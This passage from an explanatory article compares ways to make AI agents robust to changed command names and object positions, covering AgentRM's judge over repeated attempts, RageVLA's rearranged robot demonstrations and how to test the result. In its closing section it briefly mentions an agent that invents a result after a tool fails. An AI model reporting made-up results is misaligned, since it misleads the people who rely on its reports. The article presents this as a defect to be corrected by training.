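The policy in this test was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without agent training, so it had no habits from ALFWorld training that new commands could disrupt. AgentRM was trained on a slightly different version of ALFWorld, but changing the commands barely affected the agent's success. In the test by Fu and colleagues, the same policy completed only 21% of the reworded tasks with one attempt each. AgentRM's ratings therefore don't seem to depend much on the exact commands.

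However, a judge can select only from the attempts the policy produces. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is 67% for p = 0.2 but 5% for p = 0.01. Fu and colleagues measured this upper limit by counting a task as solved if any of ten random attempts succeeded. In ScienceWorld, Agent-FLAN reached only 10% and AgentRefine 40%. AgentRM would therefore do little for an agent that enters the old command in almost every attempt.

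Running five attempts takes about five times as much compute as running one, plus the compute for judging. The agent must also be able to reset the environment between attempts, because it can't undo actions such as purchases. Training takes a lot of compute too, with 40 rounds of search for each of about 12,000 tasks. The method raised the untrained policy's average score across nine sets of tasks from 52.7 to 61.5.

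The judge can also select poor attempts. With Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, AgentRM raised the overall average but lowered the score on a group of information-lookup tasks from 80.0 to 48.3. A developer should therefore compare the judge's selected attempts with single attempts on each type of task.

### Rearranging a robot's demonstrations

For robots, the equivalent of varying the command names is to vary where things are. To train RageVLA, Singh and Kanjilal started with LIBERO's 6,500 human demonstrations and divided each into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, with one object attached to each phase. They then moved the objects and carried the recorded movements along with them. If T is the object's original position and orientation, T̃ the new one, and Gₜ the gripper's original position and orientation at time t, then the gripper's new one is

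G̃ₜ = T̃ T⁻¹ Gₜ

If the gripper originally closed 2 cm above a can, it still closes 2 cm above it when the can is in its new place. A program joined the phases, ran the result in the simulator and kept it only if it completed the task. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other rooms and tables and paraphrased the instructions. This produced 132,610 training trajectories, about 20 for each human demonstration.

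RageVLA also has a separate component that gives the policy each object's location. On LIBERO-PRO's tests with swapped positions and different tasks, RageVLA succeeded in an average of 55% of episodes, compared with 11% for π0.5, the best earlier policy. π0.5 averaged about 27% in the independent re-evaluation that gave it the correct instructions, so RageVLA's true lead is probably closer to 28 points than to 44.

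On the standard tasks, RageVLA succeeded in 96% of episodes, about a point less than π0.5. When objects had a new colour, texture or size, RageVLA's success rate fell to 72%, compared with 96% for π0.5. On the long tasks in LIBERO-10, RageVLA succeeded in 45% of episodes and π0.5 in 92%. Singh and Kanjilal attribute the drop to not having varied appearance in training. Another possible reason is that π0.5 had much broader training before LIBERO, while the part of RageVLA that generates movements started from scratch.

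The RageVLA experiments did not test the data and the design separately. RageVLA succeeded 69% of the time with swapped positions when it ran without its list of objects, which suggests that the rearranged demonstrations account for much of the gain, although the policy had trained with the list. Training RageVLA on the original demonstrations and π0.5 on the rearranged ones would separate the two effects. Size seems to matter less, because nearly tripling the size of the movement component raised the overall LIBERO-PRO score only from 0.72 to 0.73.

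The main obstacle to using this method elsewhere is its reliance on the simulator, which supplied the exact object positions for training, checked every generated demonstration and made mistakes harmless. A real robot would need other ways to do all three.

### Choosing a remedy and testing the result

The choice of method should depend on the agent's recorded errors. If it plans correctly but writes old commands, random names in training are the obvious first step, because they take little effort to add and directly penalise the habit. They won't help an agent that invents a result after a tool fails; that agent needs practice with failed calls and refusals. Invented environments are worth the extra effort when the developer can't predict which tools or tasks the agent will face. A judge such as AgentRM suits a developer who can't retrain the agent, as long as the agent sometimes succeeds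 and can safely try again.

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the final test has to include changes that were absent from training. If an agent has trained on synonyms, testing it with the same ones no longer shows whether it reads the list, because it may have learned several names for each action. Even unfamiliar synonyms test only whether it copes with new names. RageVLA would have looked robust to a tester who only moved objects, because its weakness was to a kind of change absent from its training.

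A tester therefore needs both new examples of the kinds of change used in training and at least one kind that training never included. For an agent that trained with random command names, the new kind could be a different word order, as in "from countertop 1 take tomato 1", or a tool that stops working. The PAFT experiments that used one kind of altered recording at a time are a good model, because they show which abilities carried over to the other tests.
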